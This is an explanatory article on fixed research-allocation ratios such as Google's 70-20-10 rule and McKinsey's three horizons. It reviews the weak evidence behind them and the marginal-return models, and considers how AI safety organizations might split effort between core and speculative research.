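# Fixed allocation ratios for core and speculative research: 70-20-10, the three horizons and their use in AI safety organizations

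## What do 70-20-10 and the three horizons say, and where did they come from?

A fixed allocation ratio is a rule that divides an organization's effort or money among kinds of work in set percentages, regardless of which projects are available. The best-known example is 70-20-10, which Google's leaders made public in 2005. It assigns 70 percent to the core business, 20 percent to related projects and 10 percent to anything else. Managers often mention it together with the three horizons, a framework from the consulting firm McKinsey that sorts a company's businesses by when they should start to produce profit. Both address a problem common to organizations that fund research. Work on existing products usually earns money sooner and more reliably than work on new ones, but a company that only improves its existing products may eventually have none that people want.

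Safety organizations are the company teams, nonprofits, government institutes and funders whose purpose is to make advanced AI safe. They have the same problem as businesses, but they can't use profits to learn afterwards which bets were right.

The organization theorist James March gave the two sides of the problem their usual names in a 1991 article, *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*. Exploitation means using the best known option, and exploration means trying options of unknown value. March argued that the returns to exploration are less certain and arrive later, so an organization that learns from its own results tends to drift toward exploitation and can get stuck with a merely adequate method. An organization that only explores spends its resources on experiments but never gets good enough at anything to benefit from them. A reserved share, a percentage set aside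 in advance for only one kind of work, is one way to stop the drift toward exploitation.

### Core, adjacent and transformational work

Consultants usually call the three kinds of work core, adjacent and transformational. The clearest definitions are in *Managing Your Innovation Portfolio* (Nagji and Tuff, 2012), which also reported better share prices at companies whose allocations were close to 70-20-10.

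Core work improves methods or products already in use, as when Nabisco put Oreos into 100-calorie packets. Adjacent work carries existing methods or strengths to a new use. Procter & Gamble's Swiffer kept the long-handled mop that customers expected and drew on what the company knew about cleaning floors, but it used a new technology and reached new customers. Transformational work involves products, markets or methods new to the organization. Nagji and Tuff give Apple's iTunes as one example.

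They chart each project on two scales, how new the product is to the company and how new the customers are. The chart refines an older diagram by the mathematician H. Igor Ansoff, which classed each product or market as either old or new. With sliding scales, someone has to decide where core projects end and adjacent ones begin.

For a safety organization, core work might mean improving the tests it already runs on new models, and adjacent work might mean extending those tests from chatbots to agents that act on their own. The closest thing to transformational work is a speculative agenda, a line of research with its own problem, method and account of how success would help. Such an agenda has a low or unknown chance of success and offers little early feedback, but would have a large payoff if it worked. The two terms don't match exactly, because "transformational" refers to how new the work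 is to the organization, while "speculative" refers to its chance of success. A team can take up something quite new to it that is nearly sure to work.

### Google's rule

Eric Schmidt, then Google's chief executive, gave the most concrete account of the rule in Business 2.0's *My golden rule* (2005), a feature that asked 49 business figures for their most important principle. He said that managers were to spend 70 percent of their time on search and advertising, 20 percent on adjacent businesses such as Google News, Google Earth and Google Local, and 10 percent on truly new things, such as a Wi-Fi project. At first Google enforced this by putting the projects in different rooms, so that executives who had been in one room too long knew their time was out of balance. Schmidt called this "sort of a stupid device" but said it had worked quite well. By the time of the interview he had staff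 to manage how time was divided, and he said that he did spend his own time 70/20/10.

Earlier that year, Google had described the rule differently to investors. At its first analyst day, on February 9, 2005, Schmidt presented 70-20-10 as a target for dividing product investments and credited the formula to mathematical calculations by co-founder Sergey Brin, according to *Google Reveals Its Product Formula* (Hicks, 2005). The last 10 percent was for experiments that might never find users or make money. *Google's Recipe for Profit* (Internet News, 2005), an account of the same meeting, describes the rule as dividing "resources". Neither report contains the calculations. Hicks adds that Google compared the formula with its current operations and found that they were already close to it, which suggests that the numbers at least partly described what the company was already doing.

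Brin gave a reason, but again no calculation, in Google's *2004 Founders' Letter*, which he wrote in 2005 for himself and his co-founder Larry Page. He was answering two opposite complaints, that new services would distract Google from search and that Google was a "one-trick pony" that needed to diversify. He replied that "incremental resources have diminishing returns in almost any undertaking," meaning that each further unit of effort on the same work tends to add less than the one before. If the thousandth engineer on search would add less than the tenth engineer on e-mail, Google gains by moving an engineer from search to e-mail.

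This is an argument about marginal return, which is what the next unit of effort adds. It is a good argument for doing something besides search, but it does not establish the numbers 70, 20 and 10. To derive them, Brin would have needed to know how steeply returns fell in each category, and a company can hardly know that about products it has not yet invented.

The unit matters because Google could have kept the rule perfectly by one measure and broken it badly by another. Schmidt was counting managers' hours in the interview and investment at the analyst day, while Google's letter refers to "effort". By the time of the letter, Google had just grown past 3,000 people. A tenth of that staff is 300 people, while a tenth of the combined working hours of Schmidt, Page and Brin is less than a third of one person's job.

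Later statements do not settle the matter. In the interview *Larry Page* (Serwer, 2008), Page applied the rule to "resources" and said that it was a struggle to get the unrelated projects up to even 10 percent. He had repeatedly told the whole company that he wanted people to work on artificial intelligence, and had ended up with five people. The analysts of 2005 could take the 10 percent as a promise that experiments would not take over the business, but Page was treating it as a minimum that Google had trouble reaching. In *Eric Schmidt on business culture, technology, and social issues* (McKinsey Global Institute, 2011), Schmidt called 70-20-10 "a sort of allocation principle" and said that Google was constantly moving people around to achieve it, so the unit by then seems to have been staff.

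All of this comes from Google's own executives, much of it in remarks meant for investors. They gave no figures that would let an outsider check the actual split in any year.

### 20 percent time and the learning model

Google's "20 percent time" is a separate policy from 70-20-10, and the shared number has caused much confusion. It let employees spend the equivalent of one day a week on projects they chose and thought would benefit Google. Schmidt told Business 2.0 that it applied to technical staff but not to sales or management. Schmidt and Rosenberg describe it more loosely in *How Google Works*. They write that it was more like 120 percent time, since engineers often did the work on nights and weekends, and that people could save it up, as one product manager did to spend a summer on a project. They saw its purpose as giving employees freedom and checking overbearing managers.

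So 70-20-10 sorts work by its distance from the core business, and 20 percent time sorts it by who chose it. The products show how little the two have to do with each other. Brin's letter lists Google News, Google Suggest and the social network Orkut as results of 20 percent time. Suggest, which completes a query as the user types, improves search and so belongs with the core. Schmidt counted News as adjacent. Orkut, by the account in Internet News, fell into the exploratory 10 percent. Three products of the same policy thus ended up in three different categories of the ratio. (Internet News also has employees spending 10 percent of their hours on personal projects. The other sources all give 20, so this is probably a slip.)

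A model of workplace learning is also called 70-20-10, but it is unrelated to Google's rule and is no guide to dividing a research budget. Morgan McCall, Michael Lombardo and Robert Eichinger based it on a 1996 survey that asked nearly 200 executives how they believed they had learned. The executives attributed roughly 70 percent of their learning to challenging assignments, 20 percent to relationships with other people and 10 percent to courses.

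### McKinsey's three horizons

The three horizons are older than Google's rule. The McKinsey consultants Baghai, Coley and White (2000) set them out in *The Alchemy of Growth* after more than three years of research on high-performing companies. The book first appeared in 1999, and the paperback followed in 2000. They wanted to explain how a company can keep growing once its original business matures, which they say very few companies manage for long.

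In *The Alchemy of Growth*, a horizon is a group of businesses that a company expects to produce profit at about the same time. The table is based on long extracts from the book that a reader copied into a review on its desertcart page.

| | Horizon 1 | Horizon 2 | Horizon 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contents | The established businesses, which usually bring in most of the profit and cash | Fast-growing ventures that already have customers and revenue | Small but real investments in possible businesses: research projects, pilots, minority stakes |
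| Profit | Now | Substantial profit may be four or five years away | Perhaps none for a decade, if ever |
| Management's task | Defend the position, cut costs, extend the products | Raise revenue and market share | Keep many options open cheaply and drop the ones that fade |
| Who should run it | Disciplined operators who meet their plans | Builders who are comfortable with ambiguity | Champions and unconventional thinkers |

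Ideas alone do not qualify for horizon 3. A company that counts a list of ideas from a management retreat as its horizon 3 is, in the book's words, "fooling itself".

McKinsey Quarterly's *Enduring Ideas*, a short restatement of the framework, says a company has to manage all three horizons at the same time rather than in sequence. The time axis on the chart shows how ventures mature, not when to pay attention to them. Horizon 1 businesses eventually flatten out and decline, and a replacement takes years to build, so a company that waits for the decline before looking for one starts too late. Horizon 1 also needs continued attention because it supplies the cash and skills on which everything else depends. Baghai and colleagues describe companies that got the balance wrong. Some became so taken with new ventures that they neglected the core. Others had a strong core and plenty of ideas but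 few people turning the ideas into businesses, so horizon 2 stayed empty while the ideas gave everyone a false sense of security.

The book describes the way from horizon 3 to horizon 1 as a staircase. A company first seeds an option, for instance by running a pilot or buying a small stake. It then tests whether the business model works. If it does, the company repeats and extends the business, which by then has the customers and growing revenue of horizon 2. Finally, managers run it for profit as part of the core. The steps are small because nobody can predict which ventures the market will want, and because the company usually lacks some of the skills the new business needs and has to learn them on the way. Most options never reach horizon 1. The consultants analyzed more than 100 of these staircases and found the four phases in nearly all the successful ones, but this doesn't show how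 many ventures took the same early steps and failed.

The original three horizons are not a fixed allocation ratio. The restatement in McKinsey Quarterly gives no percentages, and the book extracts on desertcart include the remark that there are "no hard and fast numbers" for the ideal balance. The book's standard is that a company should have its next source of growth ready when it needs it. What that takes depends on how fast the industry is changing, how uncertain its future is, how much management and money the company can spare, and what shareholders expect. The closest the extracts come to a ratio is a warning similar to Schmidt's rule about managers' hours, but without numbers: the core business will take up all of its managers' time unless the company systematically reserves some leadership time for new ventures.

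### How the horizons acquired percentages

It is unclear who first attached 70-20-10 to the three horizons. The link can be reconstructed in two steps, though their order is a guess. Nagji and Tuff, citing Page's interview, tied the percentages to core, adjacent and transformational work in 2012. Consultants such as Kleinman and Johnston equate those categories with horizons 1, 2 and 3. Together, the two steps give each horizon a percentage, and Think Insights' *Three Horizons Of Growth*, a management reference page, describes companies as "typically following a 70-20-10 ratio" across them. *Framework for disruptive AI/ML Innovation* (2022) gives a different figure, reporting that many organizations spend 50 to 70 percent of their innovation budget on horizon 1.

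Merging the two schemes obscures the fact that Nagji and Tuff sort projects by how new they are to the company, while McKinsey's consultants sort businesses by how soon they should make a profit. A company can enter an unfamiliar market and profit within a year, or spend a decade on a better version of its main product. In research, too, how new a project is doesn't determine how long it takes, and neither scheme directly measures the chance of success. A safety organization that borrows "10 percent for horizon 3" has to decide whether it means work that is unfamiliar, slow or likely to fail.

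### Four choices that any such rule must make

Anyone who adopts a fixed allocation ratio has to decide what to count, how to classify the work, over what period the shares should hold, and who enforces them.

The meaning of a 70-20-10 split depends on what total is being divided and what unit it is measured in. Schmidt's 70 percent was a share of managers' total time, whereas the 70 percent in Nagji and Tuff is a share of innovation activity only, which excludes the ordinary running of the business. A company that puts a fifth of its total effort into innovation and splits that fifth 70-20-10 gives transformational projects 2 percent of its total effort. Research groups often count full-time equivalents (FTEs), where one FTE is one person's full working time. A safety team that counts FTEs could give a theoretical agenda a tenth of its researchers but almost none of its computing budget,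 or do the reverse for an agenda that needs large experiments.

Projects move between categories over time, even when everyone classifies them honestly. In February 2005 the mapping company Keyhole, which Google had recently bought, was in the exploratory 10 percent, according to Internet News. By November Schmidt was listing Google Earth, which Google built from Keyhole's software, in the adjacent 20 percent. Hicks reported that Schmidt also told the analysts that Google News and the shopping search Froogle would probably move from adjacent to core in time. Each such move changes the measured shares even if everyone keeps working on the same projects. If Google keeps to the ratio, moving a project out of the 10 percent makes room for a new experiment. A manager who is short of transformational work can also meet the target by relabeling an existing project.

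None of Google's public statements gives a period for the 70-20-10 split. A tenth of every week and one summer every few years can come to the same share, but a small weekly slice is of little use to somebody who needs three uninterrupted months to work on a proof. The period also has to relate to lead time, the time from starting a line of research to having something usable. A horizon 3 project that may need ten years gains little from a share that management can revise every quarter. How closely the horizons should correspond to fixed numbers of years is disputed. The entrepreneur Steve Blank, in the article behind UCSF's *Summary*, argues that new ideas now reach the market too quickly for a scheme based on time.

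Google first enforced the ratio with separate rooms, then with staff who managed executives' time, and later by moving people between projects. For years, though, Schmidt and Rosenberg write, its primary tool for managing resources was a spreadsheet that ranked its top 100 projects. Anyone in the company could see it, and managers debated it in regular meetings. Most projects had a priority from 1 to 5, but a few were labeled "new / far out" or "skunkworks". Schmidt and Rosenberg can no longer recall how those two labels differed. Engineers themselves enforced 20 percent time. In a talk that McKinsey Global Institute published, Schmidt gives the example of a manager who pleads a deadline and an engineer who promises him "100 percent of my 80 percent".

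## Do companies that follow 70-20-10 do better?

The claim that companies following 70-20-10 do better rests on one magazine article. In the May 2012 issue of Harvard Business Review, Nagji and Tuff reported that investors paid more, relative to profit, for companies that split their innovation work about 70-20-10 among core, adjacent and transformational projects. They described the study in a few sentences and published none of the data. Academic researchers have studied the broader question of whether companies that do more exploratory work are worth more, and they explain their methods well enough for others to check.

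### The 2012 study

Nagji and Tuff studied companies in the industrial, technology and consumer goods sectors to see whether any particular allocation went with significantly better performance, as measured by share price. Companies close to 70-20-10 typically had a price-to-earnings ratio 10 to 20 percent above that of their peers. The price-to-earnings ratio, or P/E, is the price of a share divided by the company's yearly profit per share. If investors pay $20 for each dollar of yearly profit at a peer company, they pay $22 to $24 at a company close to 70-20-10.

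A second result came from a separate study that was still under way. Core projects contributed about 10 percent of companies' long-term profit from innovation, adjacent projects 20 percent and transformational projects 70 percent, the reverse of the allocation. These figures describe only high performers that invested in all three kinds of work.

The two consultants were more careful than many people who cite them. They wrote that 70-20-10 was an average across industries and countries, not a "magic formula", and that most companies could use it as a starting point for discussion. They thought the right balance depends on a company's industry, competitive position and age. A company that has fallen behind may need more transformational work, as Apple did in the late 1990s when it risked the business on a few bold projects. A market leader may prefer less risk, and a start-up has hardly any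 core business to improve.

They also gave three allocations they thought made sense for particular firms: 45-40-15 for a technology company in mid-growth, 80-18-2 for a leading consumer goods company, and 70-20-10 for a diversified industrial company. They gave no results for any of the three. The average is 65-26-9, which is fairly close to 70-20-10 even though two of the three firms are far from it. An average over many successful companies could hide the same kind of spread, so it would be a poor guide for any one of them.

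### What the article leaves out

Nagji and Tuff do not say how many companies they studied, in which years, or which companies they counted as peers. They mention no controls for size, growth or debt, all of which affect share prices. They refer to "resources", "investment" and "innovation activity" without saying whether they measured money, staff or the number of projects.

They also don't explain who sorted the projects into the three kinds, or when. This matters most for the 10-20-70 returns. Once a project has grown into a large business, people easily remember it as transformational. A similar project that the company closed after six months may not be on anyone's list. If the consultants or their clients sorted projects after the results were in, hindsight could account for some of the 70 percent credited to transformational projects.

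It is also unclear whether the finding is that companies with the 70-20-10 split tend to outperform their peers, as in the main text, or that companies that outperform their peers tend to have the split, as in the summary box. The magazine's editor, Adi Ignatius, introduced the research as a look at companies that had beaten the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, and that turned out to share a pattern. But a pattern shared by successful companies is little evidence that it helped them unless it is less common among unsuccessful ones. If nine out of ten companies in both groups put a tenth of their innovation work into bold projects, that allocation doesn't explain why one group did better.

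Some evidence suggests that the pattern was common. Harvard Business Review's *Is It Real?* reports that major innovations fell from 20.4 percent of companies' development portfolios in 1990 to 11.5 percent in 2004. "Major" and "transformational" may not mean quite the same thing, but the 2004 average for companies in general was already close to 10 percent.

The comparison between sectors adds little evidence. Industrial manufacturers came closest to 70-20-10 and also had the highest P/E relative to their peers. Nagji and Tuff thought this might mean that these firms were closest to the right balance for their industry. But with only three sectors, the match could be chance, and the manufacturers could have had the highest relative P/E for many other reasons.

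### Other explanations for the premium

Even if the premium is real, the split may not have caused it. A high valuation may instead have made it easier for companies to put 10 percent into long-term projects. A company with a high share price can raise the same amount of money by selling fewer new shares, and its managers face less pressure to cut projects that won't pay off for years. A study that followed companies over time could check which came first, but the article gives no sign that this one did.

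The P/E can also rise because profits fall. A company that earns $100 million a year and has a market value of $2 billion has a P/E of 20. Suppose it moves some of its budget from quick improvements to long-term research and gives up $10 million of this year's profit. If its market value stays the same, its P/E rises to 22.2. That is a premium of 11 percent, within the range that Nagji and Tuff reported, although the shareholders are no richer. Total shareholder return over ten years would have been a better measure.

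Investors may also simply find the ratio appealing. After the study, the consultants talked to analysts who advise investment funds and found that they liked the allocation because it implied a balance between predictable growth and longer-term bets. The consultants offered this as an explanation of the premium. It is plausible, but it would mean that the premium reflected investors' expectations of the split rather than its results. Google, which the article cites as a company that "knows this well", had been presenting the ratio to investors since 2005.

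A more serious problem with the 10-20-70 returns is that the sample leaves out failures. The article cites a Corporate Strategy Board study which found that mature companies trying to enter new businesses fail as often as 99 percent of the time. A company that spent a tenth of its innovation budget on such attempts and got nothing back would be unlikely to count as a high performer, so its losses would probably be left out. The returns are also averages over past projects, which don't predict what a company's next transformational project would earn.

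Finally, both men had a commercial interest in the subject. They were partners at the consulting firm Monitor Group, where they led the innovation practice. They advised companies to agree on how ambitious their innovation should be, audit their projects thoroughly to see how far the current split was from the ideal one, and then close the gap. Monitor gave out reprints of the article with a description of its innovation services on the last page. This does not make the result wrong, but it is a good reason to want the data, which the article did not include.

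### Has anyone tested the split since?

There appears to be no published replication of the 2012 study and no independent test of the 70-20-10 split, including from 2025 or 2026. The claim has nonetheless become stronger as it spread. Viima's *70 20 10 rule of innovation*, a blog post from a company that sells innovation software, calls the ratio "proven" and says that companies with a similar allocation usually outperform their peers by 10 to 20 percent. The original figure was a difference in P/E, which is much narrower than performance. Innov8rs, a site for innovation managers, writes instead that companies have found the ratio extremely hard to follow dogmatically, and that in some instances trying to do so hurt their finances. This is an impression from practice, and neither source tests the ratio.

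The closest recent study is a master's thesis, *Strategies for Resource Allocation in Corporate Innovation Portfolio Management* (Cruz, 2024). Cruz interviewed people at five Portuguese companies, including the energy company Galp and the coffee company Delta Cafés, about how they divide resources between incremental and transformational projects. Interviews at five firms can show how managers think about the choice, but not which split produces the best returns.

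A real test would be hard to run. Researchers would have to classify each company's projects before the results were known, record what the company spent on them, and follow all the companies, including those that went bankrupt, for perhaps ten years. Companies rarely publish what they spend on each project, so researchers have looked for signs of exploratory work in public records, mainly news stories and patents.

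### Exploratory work and market value

The best-known of these studies is *Exploration, Exploitation, and Financial Performance*, by Uotila, Maula and colleagues (2009). Belderbos, Faems and colleagues used patents to study a similar question in *Technological activities and their impact on the financial performance of the firm*. A later manuscript, *Innovation and firm performance*, examined the patent question in China.

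The first two studies measured success by Tobin's Q, the market value of a company's assets divided by their value in its accounts. A high Q means investors expect the company to earn more from its assets than that accounting value would imply. Both found that Q first rises with the share of exploratory work and then falls, a pattern called an inverted U.

| Study | Companies | Measure of exploratory work | Result |
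|---|---|---|---|
| Uotila and colleagues | 279 large US manufacturing and information technology firms, 1989–2004 | Exploratory words as a share of all exploratory and exploitative words in news about the firm | Inverted U, with a peak near 73 percent |
| Belderbos and colleagues | 168 research-intensive firms in the US, Europe and Japan, 1996–2003 | Share of patenting in fields where the firm had no patents from the past five years | Inverted U, with a peak at 39 percent |
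| *Innovation and firm performance* | 1,082 listed Chinese firms, 2009–2017 | Patent classes new to the firm, relative to its number of patents | No benefit below 54.7 percent for firms that kept patenting alone |

Uotila and colleagues took their word lists directly from James March's definitions of exploration and exploitation. The exploratory words included "experiment", "search", "risk" and "innovation", and the exploitative words included "production", "efficiency" and "refinement". After the researchers had removed obvious false matches, such as "PlayStation" for "play", a program counted the words in 258,513 Reuters news items.

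The method is crude. One of the researchers' own examples is a story about two chip companies that planned to pool their design work to reduce customers' risks and costs. The program counts it toward exploration because it contains the word "risks". When human coders classified the actions of 14 companies by hand, their scores had a correlation of 0.52 with the program's, so the word count contains some real information and a lot of noise. The statistical work is more careful. The researchers followed the same firms for up to 16 years and used a method meant to account for lasting differences between firms and for the possibility that a firm's value affects how much it explores. The 2012 article shows no sign of accounting for either.

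The size of the effect follows from their estimates. For a firm in an industry with average research spending, an exploratory share *x* changes Tobin's Q by

0.321*x* − 0.221*x*²

This is highest when *x* is about 0.73, where it adds 0.117 to Q compared with no exploration. But the curve is very flat near the top. A firm with an exploration share of 0.5 already gets 0.105, about 90 percent of the possible gain, and a firm that only explores still gets 0.100. These are single-year effects. In the model, about 84 percent of a firm's Q carries over from the year before, so a lasting change would add up to more.

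The evidence that a firm's value falls when it explores beyond the optimum is weak. The squared term, which makes the curve bend, is significant only at the 10 percent level, a looser standard than the usual 5 percent. There is stronger evidence that firms with very little exploration are worth less. About 80 percent of the firms were below the estimated optimum.

The effect of the exploratory share on company value depended a good deal on how much the industry spent on research. It was almost zero in industries that spent little. Uotila and colleagues call it relatively small at average spending, and they found it large enough to matter economically only in research-intensive industries.

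Belderbos and colleagues studied only research-intensive firms, in industries such as pharmaceuticals, chemicals and electronics, and they too found that most firms were below the optimum. Patents are a more objective measure than words in the news, but they leave out exploratory work that produced nothing to patent. Patents also measure how new a field is to the firm, which isn't the same as how risky the work is. For example, a carmaker's first battery patent may come from a fairly safe improvement to an existing model.

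The Chinese results don't follow the inverted U, so it doesn't hold for every kind of company. Among firms that kept patenting without partners, more exploration did not improve financial performance until the exploration measure reached 54.7 percent. Among those that kept patenting with partners, it had no effect at any level. *Innovation and firm performance* attributes the difference to leading firms in rich countries having less left to explore, while firms with a smaller technical base have to explore a lot before their performance improves. That may be right, but the manuscript also used a different statistical method, one that models why firms choose a patenting strategy, so the method may account for the difference.

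### How many projects, and when to drop them

The 70-20-10 rule doesn't specify how many projects a company should start with the money. In *Resource allocation strategy for innovation portfolio management*, Klingebiel and Rammer (2014) used a survey of German firms to study this. They found that firms that spread their resources over more innovation projects sold more new products, and that the advantage was larger for firms that later dropped some of the projects.

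The figures here come from Klingebiel and Rammer's 2011 working paper, *Resource Allocation Flexibility for Innovation Performance*, which covers 1,484 firms. They counted the projects each firm pursued from 2006 to 2008, adjusted for the firm's size, and compared the result with sales of new products in 2008. They controlled for spending per project, staff education, industry and other factors. The estimated effect of running more projects, measured on the logarithm of sales, was larger for more novel products. It was 0.32 for all new and improved products, 0.57 for products new to the firm and 0.79 for products new to the market.

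Spending more on each project had a much smaller effect than running more projects. A 10 percent increase in spending per project was associated with only about 1 to 2 percent more sales of new products. The two effects are in different units, so it is hard to say exactly how much more the number of projects matters.

The estimated benefit of a broad portfolio was larger among the 534 firms that had discontinued at least one project than among the other firms. It was more than three times as large for new and improved products together, and about six times as large for products new to the market. Larger firms run more projects and so are more likely to have dropped one, but the result held when the researchers instead looked at whether a firm had dropped more than a certain share of its projects, such as 20 percent. The benefit was also greater in industries with unstable sales, where it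 is harder to predict which products will do well.

*Public Funding of Innovation Projects* (Rammer and Klingebiel, 2012), a summary for policymakers, reported that a broad portfolio helped firms that wanted to enter new markets or product categories but had no significant effect for less ambitious firms. Paying out a project's money in stages raised sales of the more novel products, but not sales of new and improved products as a whole.

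These results measure sales, not profit, so a firm could sell more by running twenty projects and still lose money on them. The researchers also could not measure the quality of the ideas, and a firm with many good ideas will probably both start more projects and sell more. Firms that drop projects may also be better managed in general. *Optionality and Selectiveness in Innovation* (Klingebiel and Rammer, 2021) found that these firms also tend to have dedicated portfolio managers, decide on funding in stages, and reward people for abandoning projects efficiently.

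None of this tests 70-20-10, since a firm can run many projects that are all core work. But it does show that the ratio leaves out important choices, such as how many projects to start and when to close them. One company might spend its 10 percent on a single transformational project and keep it going for years, while another starts ten small ones and closes eight. Both follow the rule, but the German evidence suggests that the second is more likely to end up with a product that is new to the market.

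### The case for some exploration and the case for 10 percent

The case for doing some exploratory work is reasonably good, at least for large companies in industries that depend on research. Two studies that used quite different measures found that most such companies would probably be worth more if they explored more. Neither study was an experiment, and the Chinese results suggest that the finding may not apply everywhere.

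The case for 10 percent in particular is very weak. The peaks at 73 and 39 percent don't show that 10 percent is too low, because a share of words or patents can't be converted into a share of a budget. A single experiment may get more news coverage than a year of routine production that cost a hundred times as much. The academic studies support the 20 percent even less, since those on market value divide work into only two kinds, with no category for adjacent projects.

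Knowing the exact best share might not help much. If the effect of exploratory spending is as flat near its peak as the curve that Uotila and colleagues estimated, a company somewhat below the best share would lose very little, while one with no exploratory work would lose much more. That would be an argument for spending something on exploratory work, whether 5 percent or 20.

These studies are even less useful to a safety organization, because they all measure success by market value, financial performance or sales. A safety organization's useful results may bring in no revenue, and investors do not price them. To choose what share of its work should be speculative, it would need another way to estimate what more speculative work would add and what it would have to give up.

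## When is a constant percentage the right way to divide a research budget?

Brin's point about diminishing returns leads to a general rule for dividing a budget, which is to keep moving effort toward the kind of work with the higher marginal return until the marginal returns are equal. Moving another researcher would then gain the organization nothing.

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce set out this rule for science in *§23. Economy of Research*. He advised scientists to start with the most rewarding study and continue until a second would be just as rewarding, then pursue both at rates that keep them equally rewarding until a third is worth starting. Peirce expected returns to diminish because, as information becomes fuller and more precise, its value grows ever more slowly while its cost rises ever faster. He had already presented an economic model of choosing research projects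 in an 1879 note. Wible (1994), in *Charles Sanders Peirce's economy of research*, argues that the note may have been the first piece of modern scientific research in economics.

The rule is hard to apply to single projects, since managers often have to fund a project fully or not at all. It works better for broad categories. *Dynamic Portfolio Selection of NPD Programs Using Marginal Returns*, an article on new product development (NPD), notes that managers can adjust spending on a whole product line in small steps.

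### Logarithmic returns

Suppose the total value of an organization's work is

*a* · ln(core) + *b* · ln(speculative)

where "core" and "speculative" are the amounts of effort spent on each and ln is the natural logarithm. A logarithm rises by the same amount every time the effort doubles, so going from 10 researchers to 20 adds as much as going from 100 to 200. The weights *a* and *b* are proportional to what a doubling is worth in each kind of work.

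The next unit of core effort adds *a*/core, and the next unit of speculative effort adds *b*/speculative. The best split makes these equal, so speculative effort should be *b*/*a* times core effort, or *b*/(*a* + *b*) of the total. This share doesn't depend on the size of the budget, so an organization with these returns should use the same percentages whether it has 10 people or 10,000. This is the main theoretical case for a fixed allocation ratio.

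With three kinds of work, the same reasoning makes 70-20-10 the best split if the weights are 7:2:1. A company that defends the rule this way has to believe that doubling its core work is worth seven times as much as doubling its transformational work. The weights may change as the organization learns more, so the best percentages may change over time even though they don't depend on the size of the budget.

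### How much the answer depends on the curve

Returns might diminish more slowly than a logarithm. A common alternative is

*a* · core^α + *b* · speculative^α

where the exponent α is between 0 and 1. At α = 0.5, value grows with the square root of effort, so doubling the effort adds 41 percent. Equal marginal returns now require

speculative / core = (*b*/*a*)^(1/(1 − α))

The budget cancels out here too, so the best percentage is still constant, but it depends heavily on α. The table's third column assumes that speculative work has a third of the weight of core work. The fourth gives the weight that would make 10 percent the best share.

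| Returns | Effect of doubling the effort | Best speculative share if *b*/*a* = 1/3 | *b*/*a* that makes 10 percent best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | Adds the same amount each time | 25% | 0.11 |
| α = 0.2 | Adds 15 percent | 20% | 0.17 |
| α = 0.5 | Adds 41 percent | 10% | 0.33 |
| α = 0.8 | Adds 74 percent | 0.4% | 0.64 |

At α = 0.8, core work hardly gets less productive as it grows, so it gets almost the whole budget. Two managers who assume different returns curves can also agree to give speculative work 10 percent while disagreeing widely about what it is worth.

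*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) models how an AI company might divide its computing power among research, safety and customers, assuming that the return on each use grows with the square root of the computing power it gets. If no other limit applies, the best shares are proportional to the squares of the weights given to each use, so weights of 3 to 1 give shares of 9 to 1. Under these assumptions, a 70-20-10 split would need weights of about 2.6:1.4:1 rather than 7:2:1.

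The curve also determines what an organization should do when one kind of work gets cheaper, as some core safety work is now. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes AI agents that developed training methods to reduce ten measurable failures, such as deception and sycophancy, in small models. The agents tried about 150 methods per failure. On all seven failures for which human researchers had proposed ideas, the best AI method beat the best human one, and it took the agents 6.4 hours on average to get there. The comparison was uneven because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results. Still, an agent cost only about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 for a human researcher.

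If the price of core work fell by a factor of 37.5, the ratio of those two wages, an organization with logarithmic returns should keep the same split and get more core work for its money. With square-root returns and *b*/*a* = 1/3, the best speculative share would drop from 10 percent to 0.3 percent, because buying much more core work would be worthwhile at the lower price.

The real fall in cost is smaller, because the $4 does not cover the chips for the experiments and people still have to choose what to measure. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025) finds that AI's effect on a field depends on the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how much the remaining tasks slow the research. If AI took over tasks that made up 80 percent of a project's cost, at 1/37.5 of the price, the total cost would fall only by a factor of about 4.5.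 The best share would then be 2.4 percent.

Neither formula has an upper limit on benefit, but measurable safety work often does. Once a model almost never fails a test, further work on that test adds little, and money saved on core work is better spent elsewhere.

### Why research might have logarithmic returns

Owen Cotton-Barratt made the main argument for logarithmic returns in a series of essays in 2014 and 2015, while at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He began with a single problem, such as building an economical fusion reactor, and assumed that researchers solve it only once they have spent a certain amount of effort. Nobody knows that amount, even to within a factor of ten. As a rough test for this degree of uncertainty, he suggested that no tenfold range, such as 100 to 1,000 researcher-years, should have more than a 30 percent chance of containing the answer.

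If every tenfold range between a lower limit *x* and an upper limit *y* is equally likely, the chance of success by the time researchers have spent *z* is

ln(*z*/*x*) / ln(*y*/*x*)

For a problem that could take anywhere from 10 to 10,000 researcher-years, each doubling of effort within that range adds 10 percentage points to the chance of success. The expected return is therefore logarithmic, even though the problem will either be solved or not. Here *b* is the value of a solution divided by ln(*y*/*x*), so a solution of the same value justifies less effort when the range of possible difficulty is wider. Cotton-Barratt (2014), in *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, used the model to derive a formula for the expected benefit to society per dollar of research.

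Oddly, the model gives an agenda a larger *b* the longer it goes without success. If the problem above is still unsolved after 1,000 researcher-years, only the range from 1,000 to 10,000 remains. The next researcher-year is then three times as likely to bring success as the original estimate implied for that stage, so *b* is three times as large. This is right if the problem can definitely be solved within 10,000 researcher-years. But Cotton-Barratt acknowledges that some problems are impossible, and long failure is also evidence that a problem is one of them.

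The approximation is also poor when people know more about how difficult a project is. For example, if the project includes 1,000 units of routine work, it has no chance of success until that work is done. If a slow method is certain to succeed after 100,000 units of work, the chance of success jumps at that point.

Cotton-Barratt used a different argument for a whole field. He assumed that it contains many separate problems whose difficulties span several orders of magnitude, and that the benefit of solving a problem is unrelated to its difficulty. If as many problems take 100 to 1,000 units of effort as take 10 to 100, the harder group takes ten times the effort to solve and brings the same total benefit. Each tenfold increase in effort therefore adds about the same benefit.

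The result holds fairly well even if researchers know nothing about the problems and work on all of them at once. Cotton-Barratt modeled this in a spreadsheet with 100 equally valuable problems, each 5 percent harder than the one before. A logarithmic law predicts that the marginal return falls by a factor of 2 between 1,000 and 2,000 units of effort, but it fell by a factor of 1.4. With 200 problems, which span a wider range of difficulty, it fell by a factor of 1.9.

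He excluded fields in which one discovery is worth far more than the next best, and warned that the approximation can fail near the beginning or end of a field. Speculative agendas are often young and depend on one large success, so the argument about fields fits them badly. The argument about single problems fits them better, as long as the actual results aren't expected to follow a smooth curve.

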